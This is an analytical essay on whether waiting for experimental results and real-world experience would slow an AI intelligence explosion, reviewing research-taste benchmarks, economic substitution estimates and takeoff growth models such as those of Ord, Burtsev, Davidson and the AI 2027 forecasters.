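Many experiments in AI research give results within hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight research problems meant to resemble the work of leading AI companies, and scoring an attempt at one typically takes under ten minutes. A whole project fits into 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI. A company with 10,000 of these chips could finish 10,000 such projects within a week.

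Training a leading model takes much longer. In 2024 Meta reported on a 54-day stretch of the main training run for its Llama 3.1 model, which used about 16,000 chips. Only six 54-day runs would fit into a year one after another. Extra copies of an AI researcher don't help much. A pooled learner can make up for slow feedback by trying many things at once, but a million copies in one company would have to share the same chips, and a software intelligence explosion by definition leaves the number of chips roughly fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn say of their own test that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster of chips only allows more experiments in each round.

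Researchers can shorten the wait for results by tracking a model's errors during training and stopping runs that are going badly. They also train a series of small models and use the results to predict how a large one will perform. Davidson expects that AI companies would have to use less computing power for each training run for an intelligence explosion to become very fast.

But the value of some ideas becomes clear only at large scale. A laboratory that tested the Transformer only on small collections of images, where older designs did better, would probably have dropped it. Davidson suggests that progress in algorithms might be half as fast if companies could not keep increasing the computing power used in training. He thinks this could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion, but he classes it as a shortage of computing power rather than of data. It is also partly a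 shortage of experience, because someone has to judge which small results will hold up in a full-size model and can check that judgement only a few times a year. Premise 2 probably holds best in this part of AI research.

### Research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Researchers get feedback on some of these skills much sooner than on others. A researcher may know by the evening whether an experiment was informative, but people who chose to work on neural networks in the 1990s had to wait until about 2012 for results that persuaded most of their field.

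The essay *You Can't Skip Exploration* argues that research taste is specific to a field and that people acquire it mainly by doing research there. It compares taste to capital that loses value over time, slowly in a stable field but quickly in AI. If the comparison is right, an AI could not acquire research taste once and rely on it throughout a takeoff, because a takeoff that transformed the field every month would make last month's taste obsolete. But the experiments that transformed the field would also supply new experience, so the AI could keep its taste current if it learned enough from each one.

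The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes research taste central to its forecasts. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI first automates all of a company's coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. The model measures taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment:

research effort = research taste × number of experiments run in a given time

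Doubling taste therefore has the same effect as running twice as many experiments. Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing. The growth rate of *S* is proportional to research effort divided by *S*^β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the number of chips and experiments stays fixed, and taste improves in proportion to *S*^*m*. The growth rate is then proportional to

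*S*^(*m* − β)

If *m* is larger than β, better taste alone makes each doubling take less time than the last as software improves. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. If *m* exceeded β by 0.1, each doubling would take about 7% less time than the one before. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, puts the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year at 30%, slightly above the 26% his version of the model gives.

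In the model, research taste depends on computing power and software efficiency, regardless of what outcomes the system has seen, so a better-trained system has better taste as soon as it exists. Someone who believes in the experience bottleneck would reject this assumption, at least for choosing problems. The forecasters say that only some of the model's numbers rest on data and the rest are guesses, so independent tests of research taste are important.

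### Predicting which idea will work

The easiest part of research taste to test is predicting the result of an experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing ideas from a conference paper, such as two ways of getting a model to break its own safety rules, had done better on most of the paper's tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool to find and summarise earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs it was right 77% of the time, up from about 52% before training. Other leading models of the time did no better than chance. The marking was strict, though, because a model got no credit if it changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas.

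Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 specialists in language processing. Groups of five voted on 45 of the pairs and got 22 right, which is surprisingly no better than chance. The trained system got 29 right, but a difference of seven pairs is weak evidence that it was better than the specialists. The system's accuracy fell to 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas. That is still above chance, but the drop suggests that published comparisons may be easier to predict.

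In a larger study, *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, small models trained on a collection of 11,488 pairs reached 77.1%. GPT-5, a far larger model without this training, reached 61.1%. This supports premise 1, because practice with outcomes taught the small models something that GPT-5's general ability did not. But it counts against premise 3, because the models learned from results that other people had already waited for. AI research suits this method unusually well, since its papers report results in tables that a program can read.

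Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict the direction and size of the change an idea would make to a result. They collected and carried out 288 ideas for past machine-learning competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas it was scored on, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, the idea it ranked highest would on average bring √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea available. When the same model was set to reason the least, its predictions accounted for only 35% of the variation, which corresponds to 59% of the best gain. More reasoning therefore replaced some trial and error, but far from all of it. All the models also underestimated large changes, which are the ones a rapid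 takeoff would depend on most. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run first, but can't yet replace running them.

### Running a research project

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* is the most direct test of the quantity in the takeoff model. The AI being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while an assistant model, the same for every participant, writes the code and runs the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 human researchers to attempt the same tasks with the same assistant, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then compared how much compute the AI and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. An AI that needs half as much has a multiplier of 2.

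The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This is strong evidence that AI can acquire research taste quickly where results come quickly. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Recent models seem to have improved more at reaching a good result efficiently than at finding a much better one.

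The best human researchers first measured how much a result varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final submissions for a component that was new to the research literature and found none. The human submissions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one.

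Every task came with a clear and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half or slightly more, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also never asked the models to choose a problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate for research taste into the AI Futures Project's model, using the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters. The chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste in large-scale research and the ability to choose problems both improve at that same rate.

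### Choosing what to work on

Models look much weaker when they have to decide what is worth doing. In *rTaste* (2026), Kanke gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose follow-up experiments. Each model ranked its own proposals, and other AI systems then tried to carry out all of them. Of 415 proposals, AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models had many good ideas but were poor at telling which were best. A model's first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better guide than the proposal the model had written first.

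*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research that people in the same fields went on to do. The models were fairly good at finding the directions people worked on, but less good at turning them into the approaches people pursued. They remained well below the human level even when they generated up to 17 times as many proposals, so running more copies of an AI is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. However, agreement with other researchers is a doubtful measure of taste, because an AI that noticed something everyone else had missed would also score badly.

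Human taste is not a very reliable standard either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced researchers to rate proposals for AI safety research. At first, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly and confidently preferred one proposal. They estimate that other experts agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experts may also have been wrong. Developers who trained a model's taste on expert opinion would therefore be using rather unreliable data.

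The test closest to real research is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have preferred answers that resembled their own. But this design avoids the biggest weakness of the other tests, because the agents could not succeed merely by improving a score that somebody else had chosen.

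### Who sets the direction in AI companies

The division of labour inside AI companies looks similar. According to Kanke, leading companies say that AI agents now produce a large part of their code and help run more and more experiments. These companies have an interest in appearing to lead the field, but Kanke also cites an outside source, METR's 2026 risk assessment. It covered agents inside four leading companies and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

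AI has therefore taken over the work with quick feedback first, as we would expect if experience were the bottleneck. But companies could have other reasons for leaving the rest to people. Managers may not want to delegate decisions about billions of dollars to an AI, and nobody would learn quickly whether it had made them well. Some of the remaining work also has little to do with choosing experiments. Reed told Transformer that AI research includes coordinating dozens of research programmes and running computing clusters the size of small cities.

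An explosion could begin while people still do this work. Davidson expects that at AI-human parity people would keep the tasks for which AI has little training data. He thinks that without people, AI would rely on constant testing and a huge amount of thinking, which would slow it down but not stop it. But if people keep these tasks, they limit the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, if human decisions take up a tenth of a research project's time and can't be made faster, automating everything else can make the project at most ten times faster.

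The evidence so far is against premise 4 in its broadest form, because AI has improved quickly at designing experiments without first acquiring judgement about medicine or politics. The evidence does not rule out a narrower version, that a rapid takeoff needs judgement about research directions. There is not yet evidence that AI can learn this kind of judgement from quick experiments.

### New techniques and better data

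Davidson expects two slowdowns even if AI can do all of today's AI research. One, which he calls the paradigm tax, arises because models learned today's techniques from millions of human-written explanations and examples, and from practice tasks that people built over many years. If AI invents something as important as the Transformer, nobody will have written anything about it. An AI that matches people at using existing techniques could therefore be worse than them at using the ones it invents.

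As long as models need many examples to learn something, AI would have to write a large and varied collection of material about each new technique, and Davidson notes that models often learn less well from such material than from human writing. Writing it would be worth the effort only for some inventions. Companies would either spend time teaching their models a technique or avoid using it, and both would slow progress. This slowdown would end once AI could learn a new technique from a few examples.

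This slowdown resembles the experience bottleneck inside AI research, since the know-how for a new technique doesn't exist until somebody has used it. But copies of an AI could gain that know-how in parallel, as fast as their chips allow. A reader of Davidson's article raises a harder objection, that an explosion might be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because taste goes out of date as research advances and only an efficient learner could keep replacing it. Davidson's answer depends on AI reaching parity before it learns that efficiently, by making up for inefficient learning with speed, knowledge and many copies. Nobody has yet seen whether those advantages would be enough.

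The other slowdown concerns the quality of training data. Davidson argues that companies have so far mostly improved their data by bringing it closer to the best human work, for example by filtering out bad text and hiring experts to demonstrate their jobs. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. No expert can demonstrate work that is better than any person can do, so AI would have to construct better examples itself by thinking about each one for a long time, which uses scarce computing power.

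He doesn't think this would stop progress, because people can often set a problem and check the answer without being able to solve it. He also admits that data in some fields has been close to the best human level for a while. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. But he seems to have in mind fields where answers are easy to check, so the slowdown could be larger for research taste. Davidson says that AI companies have plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research taste.

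He would be surprised if the two slowdowns together made the explosion take more than twice as long, and he doesn't expect them to stop it from accelerating. This is a guess, and he offers no measurements to support it. He is less confident about the period before the explosion, when he thinks a lack of suitable data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. That would postpone takeoff but would not necessarily slow it once it began.

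### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI could multiply the amount of thinking that goes into research while the computing for experiments stays fixed. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce computing with more thought, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, research eventually stalls for lack of experiments, even if the amount of thinking keeps growing.

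A common formula for research effort *F*, with computing *K* and thinking *L* given equal weight, is

*F* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If *K* stays at 1, the formula gives these results.

| Increase in thinking | Increase in research effort if σ = 0.5 | Increase in research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 30 times |
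| 10,000 times | 2.00 times | 2,550 times |

The figures for σ = 0.5 match those from Amdahl's law for work in which half the time is spent waiting. Research effort can grow without limit when σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing per researcher. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. In their basic model, σ is 2.58, which makes computing and researchers good substitutes.

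In their other model, researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models, however much computing each one takes. The number of experiments a company can run is

*x* × computing for research / computing for training its latest models

where *x* shows how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn what would happen at full size. If experiments a thousandth of the size are enough, *x* is 1,000. The latest models grew so fast that the cost of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Companies kept buying more computing all the same, as one would expect if thought can't replace it. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thought without extra experiments achieves nothing.

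The two models give different results because the basic model uses the price of raw computing and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. By the first measure, companies were switching to something that had become cheaper, while by the second they were paying more for something they could not do without. Whitfill and Wu think an explosion is at least possible if the basic model is right and implausible if the other one is.

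The data are too limited to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and they had to guess many of the wages. They lacked figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. With *x* fixed, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The basic estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

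Whitfill and Wu treat *x* as fixed. An AI that became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments would raise *x*, and so get more useful experiments from the same chips. This skill would be an especially valuable form of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's test can't show whether AI is acquiring it, because the tasks run on a single chip, and checking a prediction about a full-size model takes a full-size training run.

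## What a minimum waiting time does to takeoff

If testing an idea requires a full-size training run that takes two months, researchers can do at most six tests in sequence per year, however clever they are. Waiting for real outcomes would limit takeoff in the same way if each improvement depended on them. Most growth equations for AI leave out such waits, and as a result some predict infinite ability within a few years.

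### How growth can reach infinity

Let *A* be some measure of AI's ability. The usual equation is

rate of improvement = *kA*^*r*

where *k* is a constant and *r* shows how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If *r* is 1, twice the ability brings twice the rate of improvement, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time, by a factor of 2^(*r* − 1). The doubling times then shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Starting from an ability of *A*₀, growth reaches infinity after a time of

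1 / (*k*(*r* − 1)*A*₀^(*r* − 1))

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists' models arrive at a value for *r*. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Two effects reduce the benefit. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. New ideas also become harder to find, at a rate β. Together these give

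*r* = 1 + λ − β

so growth runs away whenever λ is larger than β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this could plausibly happen even if the amount of hardware stayed constant.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes ability will actually become infinite. Forecasters use the equation because it may accurately describe a long period of growth before some other factor becomes the main limit. A minimum waiting time could become that limit quite early.

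### Solomonoff's doublings

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple route to infinity. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Suppose that AI systems take over the research behind this progress and that the next doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

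2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This is the usual equation with *r* equal to 2. It requires research projects to become very short, since the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes. The AI would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in those two minutes.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four still end at years 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, but each later one takes three months. By the end of year 5, the computers have doubled in speed nine times and are 512 times as fast as at the start. The table shows how much the result depends on the minimum.

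| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings by the end of year 5 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinitely many, by year 4 | Infinite |
| 1 month | 18 | 262,144 times |
| 3 months | 9 | 512 times |
| 6 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 1 year | 4 | 16 times |

A three-month minimum rules out infinite growth but still allows 16-fold growth each year from year 4 onwards, when a doubling takes an eighth of the time it took at the start. The minimum is therefore a valid mathematical objection to Solomonoff's forecast, but change would still be extraordinarily fast.

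### What a fixed generation time rules out

Ord proves a more general result about the generation time, which is how long one full round of AI improving its successor takes. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so ability is still finite on that date.

Growth can become infinite within a finite period only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that period. Halving the time with each generation is enough. Generations of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total eventually exceeds any number of years. If generation times shrink fast enough, even tiny gains per generation produce infinite growth, as long as the gains add up without limit.

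Research could continue during the wait, and a company might start on the next model before it knows how the last one turned out. Ord models this with an equation in which today's rate of improvement depends on what AI could do some fixed time *T* ago. During the first period of length *T*, the rate depends only on abilities from before the start, which are finite, so ability at the end of the period is finite too. The same reasoning applies to every later period.

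However, a minimum generation time doesn't limit how much AI improves in each round. Suppose each round adds the square of the current ability, so a system with ability *A* produces one with ability *A* + *A*². Starting from 1, ability would rise to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. With three-month rounds, it would be 1,806 times as high after a year and over three million times as high after 15 months. This is much faster than exponential growth, although the rounds don't get shorter.

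This is a serious gap in the bottleneck argument if it relies on waiting alone. A sceptic also has to explain why a learner can learn only a limited amount from each round of outcomes. Sometimes there is a good explanation. With the 60-dial lock, for example, nobody could test the later dials until the earlier ones were right. But a learner that had missed one simple principle might gain a great deal from a single round that revealed it.

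Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign the software that surrounds a model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model doesn't change. Designing a better way to train models on text takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI replaced slow human steps, settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate once the remaining steps could not be shortened, and then level off.

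Ord's examples are mostly waits for engineering and training, so they do not show that experience sets the minimum waiting time. He also warns that a constant tenfold speedup in AI research, which would produce a decade of progress every year, could be dangerously fast on its own.

Rising growth rates alone also can't confirm an explosion. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

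### When improvements amplify themselves

Ord's theorem concerns the extreme case of infinite growth. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks the more modest question of whether a small improvement in AI leads to larger ones later or its effect dies out.

Suppose a company makes one extra improvement to its AI. The company is now slightly ahead of where it would have been, but further progress is harder from there, so its lead tends to shrink. The improved AI also does better research, which tends to widen the lead after a delay τ. This delay covers everything from making the improvement to having a better successor at work. Burtsev compares the two effects with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

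*R* = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and gets into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Small improvements grow from one round to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

The delay does not appear in this formula, but it does affect how fast improvements amplify. If *v* is the current speed of progress and the lead grows at a steady rate λ (a different quantity from the λ in Ord's formula), Burtsev's equation is

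λ + *v*σ = *v*σ*Re*^(−λτ)

When research is very fast, *v*σ is much larger than λ, so dividing both sides by *v*σ leaves approximately

1 = *Re*^(−λτ), which gives λ = (ln *R*) / τ

With *R* equal to 2, the lead doubles once per delay. A six-month delay allows two doublings in a year, making the lead 4 times as large. A one-month delay allows twelve, making it 4,096 times as large. More staff or chips could bring a company closer to the limit, but only a shorter delay or a higher *R* could raise the limit.

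The delay matters much less at slower research speeds. If *v*σ is 1 per year, the full equation implies that the lead grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year with a six-month delay and 2.4 with a one-month delay. Waiting for outcomes therefore hinders an extremely fast takeoff more than a moderately fast one.

These figures describe small improvements, and AI's total ability need not grow at the same rate. Burtsev also simulates whole trajectories, with a six-month delay in all his main scenarios. The time from human-level AI to superintelligence is 72 years if AI contributes nothing to its own improvement, and 2.7 years with strong feedback. In the most extreme scenario it is 0.45 years, which is shorter than the delay. This can happen because the speed of research depends on AI's ability six months earlier, which was already high enough to make research very fast.

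The feedback strengths are invented, and Burtsev stresses that the scenarios are not forecasts. But they do show that takeoff need not last longer than one feedback delay. In the scenarios where *R* rises above 1, progress eventually becomes so hard that *R* falls back below 1, unless a new approach opens up more room for improvement.

A lack of experience could still affect whether improvements amplify at all, because it could leave the AI with poor judgement. Such an AI might produce thousands of plausible research ideas that fail in testing, which would lower χ and perhaps bring *R* below 1. If the AI gained better judgement from slow outcomes, *R* could rise above 1 later, so the wait would postpone the start of the explosion as well as slowing it down.

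### A longer step or a fixed wait

Davidson argues in his article for Forethought that a shortage of data would lengthen every step of an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. In his example, AI without data problems would take 4 months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made each step 50% longer, the steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months. The explosion would last 7.5 months instead of 5, but the second step would still take a quarter as long as the first.

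His reason is that the handicap is about the same at each stage. The lack of human experts to learn from, for example, makes every improvement beyond human level harder, but it hinders later improvements no more than earlier ones. The two slowdowns described earlier therefore reduce the speed only once.

This reasoning is sound if the handicap multiplies the length of each step by a constant factor. Waiting for outcomes may instead add a constant number of months to each step. Suppose each step would take a quarter as long as the one before if there were no data problems. The table compares a 50% slowdown with an unavoidable wait of two months per step.

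| Step | No data problem | Every step 50% longer | Two months added to every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 month | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 0.25 months | 0.38 months | 2.25 months |
| 4 | 0.06 months | 0.09 months | 2.06 months |
| All four | 5.3 months | 8.0 months | 13.3 months |

A 50% slowdown and a fixed two-month wait both lengthen the first step from four months to six, so they can't be told apart at that point. By the fourth step, the slowdown adds about a day, while the fixed wait still adds two months. Steps with a fixed wait get shorter at first, but they can never take less than two months, which is Ord's minimum generation time.

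Davidson's argument also fails if the handicap grows. The early steps might depend on experiments that take days, and the later ones on choosing research directions whose value takes years to become clear. In his example, if the handicap made the first step 50% longer, it would have to make the second more than six times as long as it would otherwise be for the second to take at least as long as the first. That is a large increase, but the difference between an overnight experiment and a two-year research programme is far larger.

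Acceleration could also fail for a reason unrelated to waiting for outcomes. Davidson thinks algorithms might improve only half as fast if the computing power used for training didn't grow, which would halve his measure of the returns to research. Like the *r* in the growth equation, this measure has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate, so halving it from 1.5 to 0.75 would prevent the explosion.

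Davidson would probably respond to the table by saying that AI research doesn't have to wait a fixed time for the outside world, since AI companies can test most of their ideas themselves. If so, the months spent recording nurses and managers come after the explosion and don't slow it. His argument for acceleration therefore depends on rejecting premise 4, the claim that a rapid takeoff needs slowly acquired judgement.

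### Acceleration confined to AI research

Software could improve at an accelerating rate inside AI companies while AI's performance in hospitals or ministries improved slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make it useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to feed back into AI research for this acceleration to happen.

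Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow acceleration to come first, mainly in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. This could happen because AI already beats people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, whereas progress elsewhere may require data that nobody has collected. There might be breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields progress slowly. That is close to the weak version of the experience bottleneck, in which rapid gains are confined to some fields.

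Ord also argues that, even with unlimited computing power, a system built with current methods might not do well at tasks where no algorithm can judge the quality of its work. Measured software efficiency could therefore rise sharply while the system remained worse than people at some important tasks.

The separation may not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning after release. Narrow progress would then quickly become broad. This is essentially the breakthrough Davidson expects, and nothing in their model rules it out or makes it likely.

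Progress could also stall if AI can improve only part of a system. Suppose that two necessary computing processes each account for half the cost of running a model, and AI can improve just one of them. Making that process free would only double the model's efficiency, for the same reason that Amdahl's law limits the value of faster thinking. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts that are easy to test until the remaining parts limit further progress.

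They also roughly estimate whether AI progress would already keep speeding up without more researchers or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate that for progress to keep speeding up this way, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. If that gain built up over the 16 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8, each point was worth

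4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

The 9% figure is below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was very likely too high. But 9% is an average over a period that began in February 2025, and the benefit per point has probably increased since then. The threshold is also uncertain, because they had to assume how fast spending on different kinds of research was growing. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the feedback was not strong enough over the period as a whole, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

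### Four timetables

Forecasters who disagree about the speed of AI progress often have different waiting times in mind. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind *AI 2027*, starts from an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, only faster and more cheaply. Its median forecast is that superintelligence follows about a year later, with wide margins of error, even if the computing power used for training does not increase. That timetable depends on how long experiments and training runs take inside an AI company. Only about six two-month training runs fit in a year, so AI would have to improve a great deal in each one, or companies would have to find faster ways to train it.

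The same forecasters have since moved the starting date back. Their new model, reported in AI Futures (2025), puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one did, mainly because they now expect AI to speed up research less before that point. A later start does not in itself make the takeoff slower.

Davidson's timetable has two stages. The first is the software intelligence explosion, which depends mainly on research and training time. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, his model gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about a 40% chance that it would compress them into four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% and 10%. In the second stage, AI would learn the rest of the economy's jobs from real data. Davidson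 guesses this would take less than a year in competitive industries, a figure that depends on his four months of recording and on how long companies take to agree to share what they know.

Amodei's forecast for biology depends on how fast living things respond in experiments and clinical trials. It sounds far more cautious than *AI 2027*, but both could be right, because a superintelligence might exist after one year and still need several more years to find out which of its drugs worked.

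Reed contradicts *AI 2027* and Davidson by putting the wait for the outside world before superintelligence rather than after it. AI systems must do real work, customers must respond, and the results must get back to developers before the next round can begin. He gives no date or growth rate, but says the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years.

| Forecast | Speed | Main wait |
|---|---|---|
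| *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland | About a year from superhuman coding to superintelligence | Experiments and training runs |
| Davidson, for Forethought | Probably at least three years of AI progress in one, then most work in competitive industries within another year | Research and training, then recording real work and getting companies' consent |
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years | Experiments on living things and clinical trials |
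| Reed | No date or rate given, but superintelligence does not quickly follow automated AI research | Using AI in the economy and learning from the results |

The length of Reed's delay depends on how many rounds of real work must happen one after another. If AI needed five year-long rounds to become better than people at almost everything, the process would take at least five years. The delay also depends on whether AI learns industries one at a time or all at once. Reed finds it plausible that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will try to take over one industry after another. If each of ten industries required two years of practice, learning them in turn would take twenty years instead of two.
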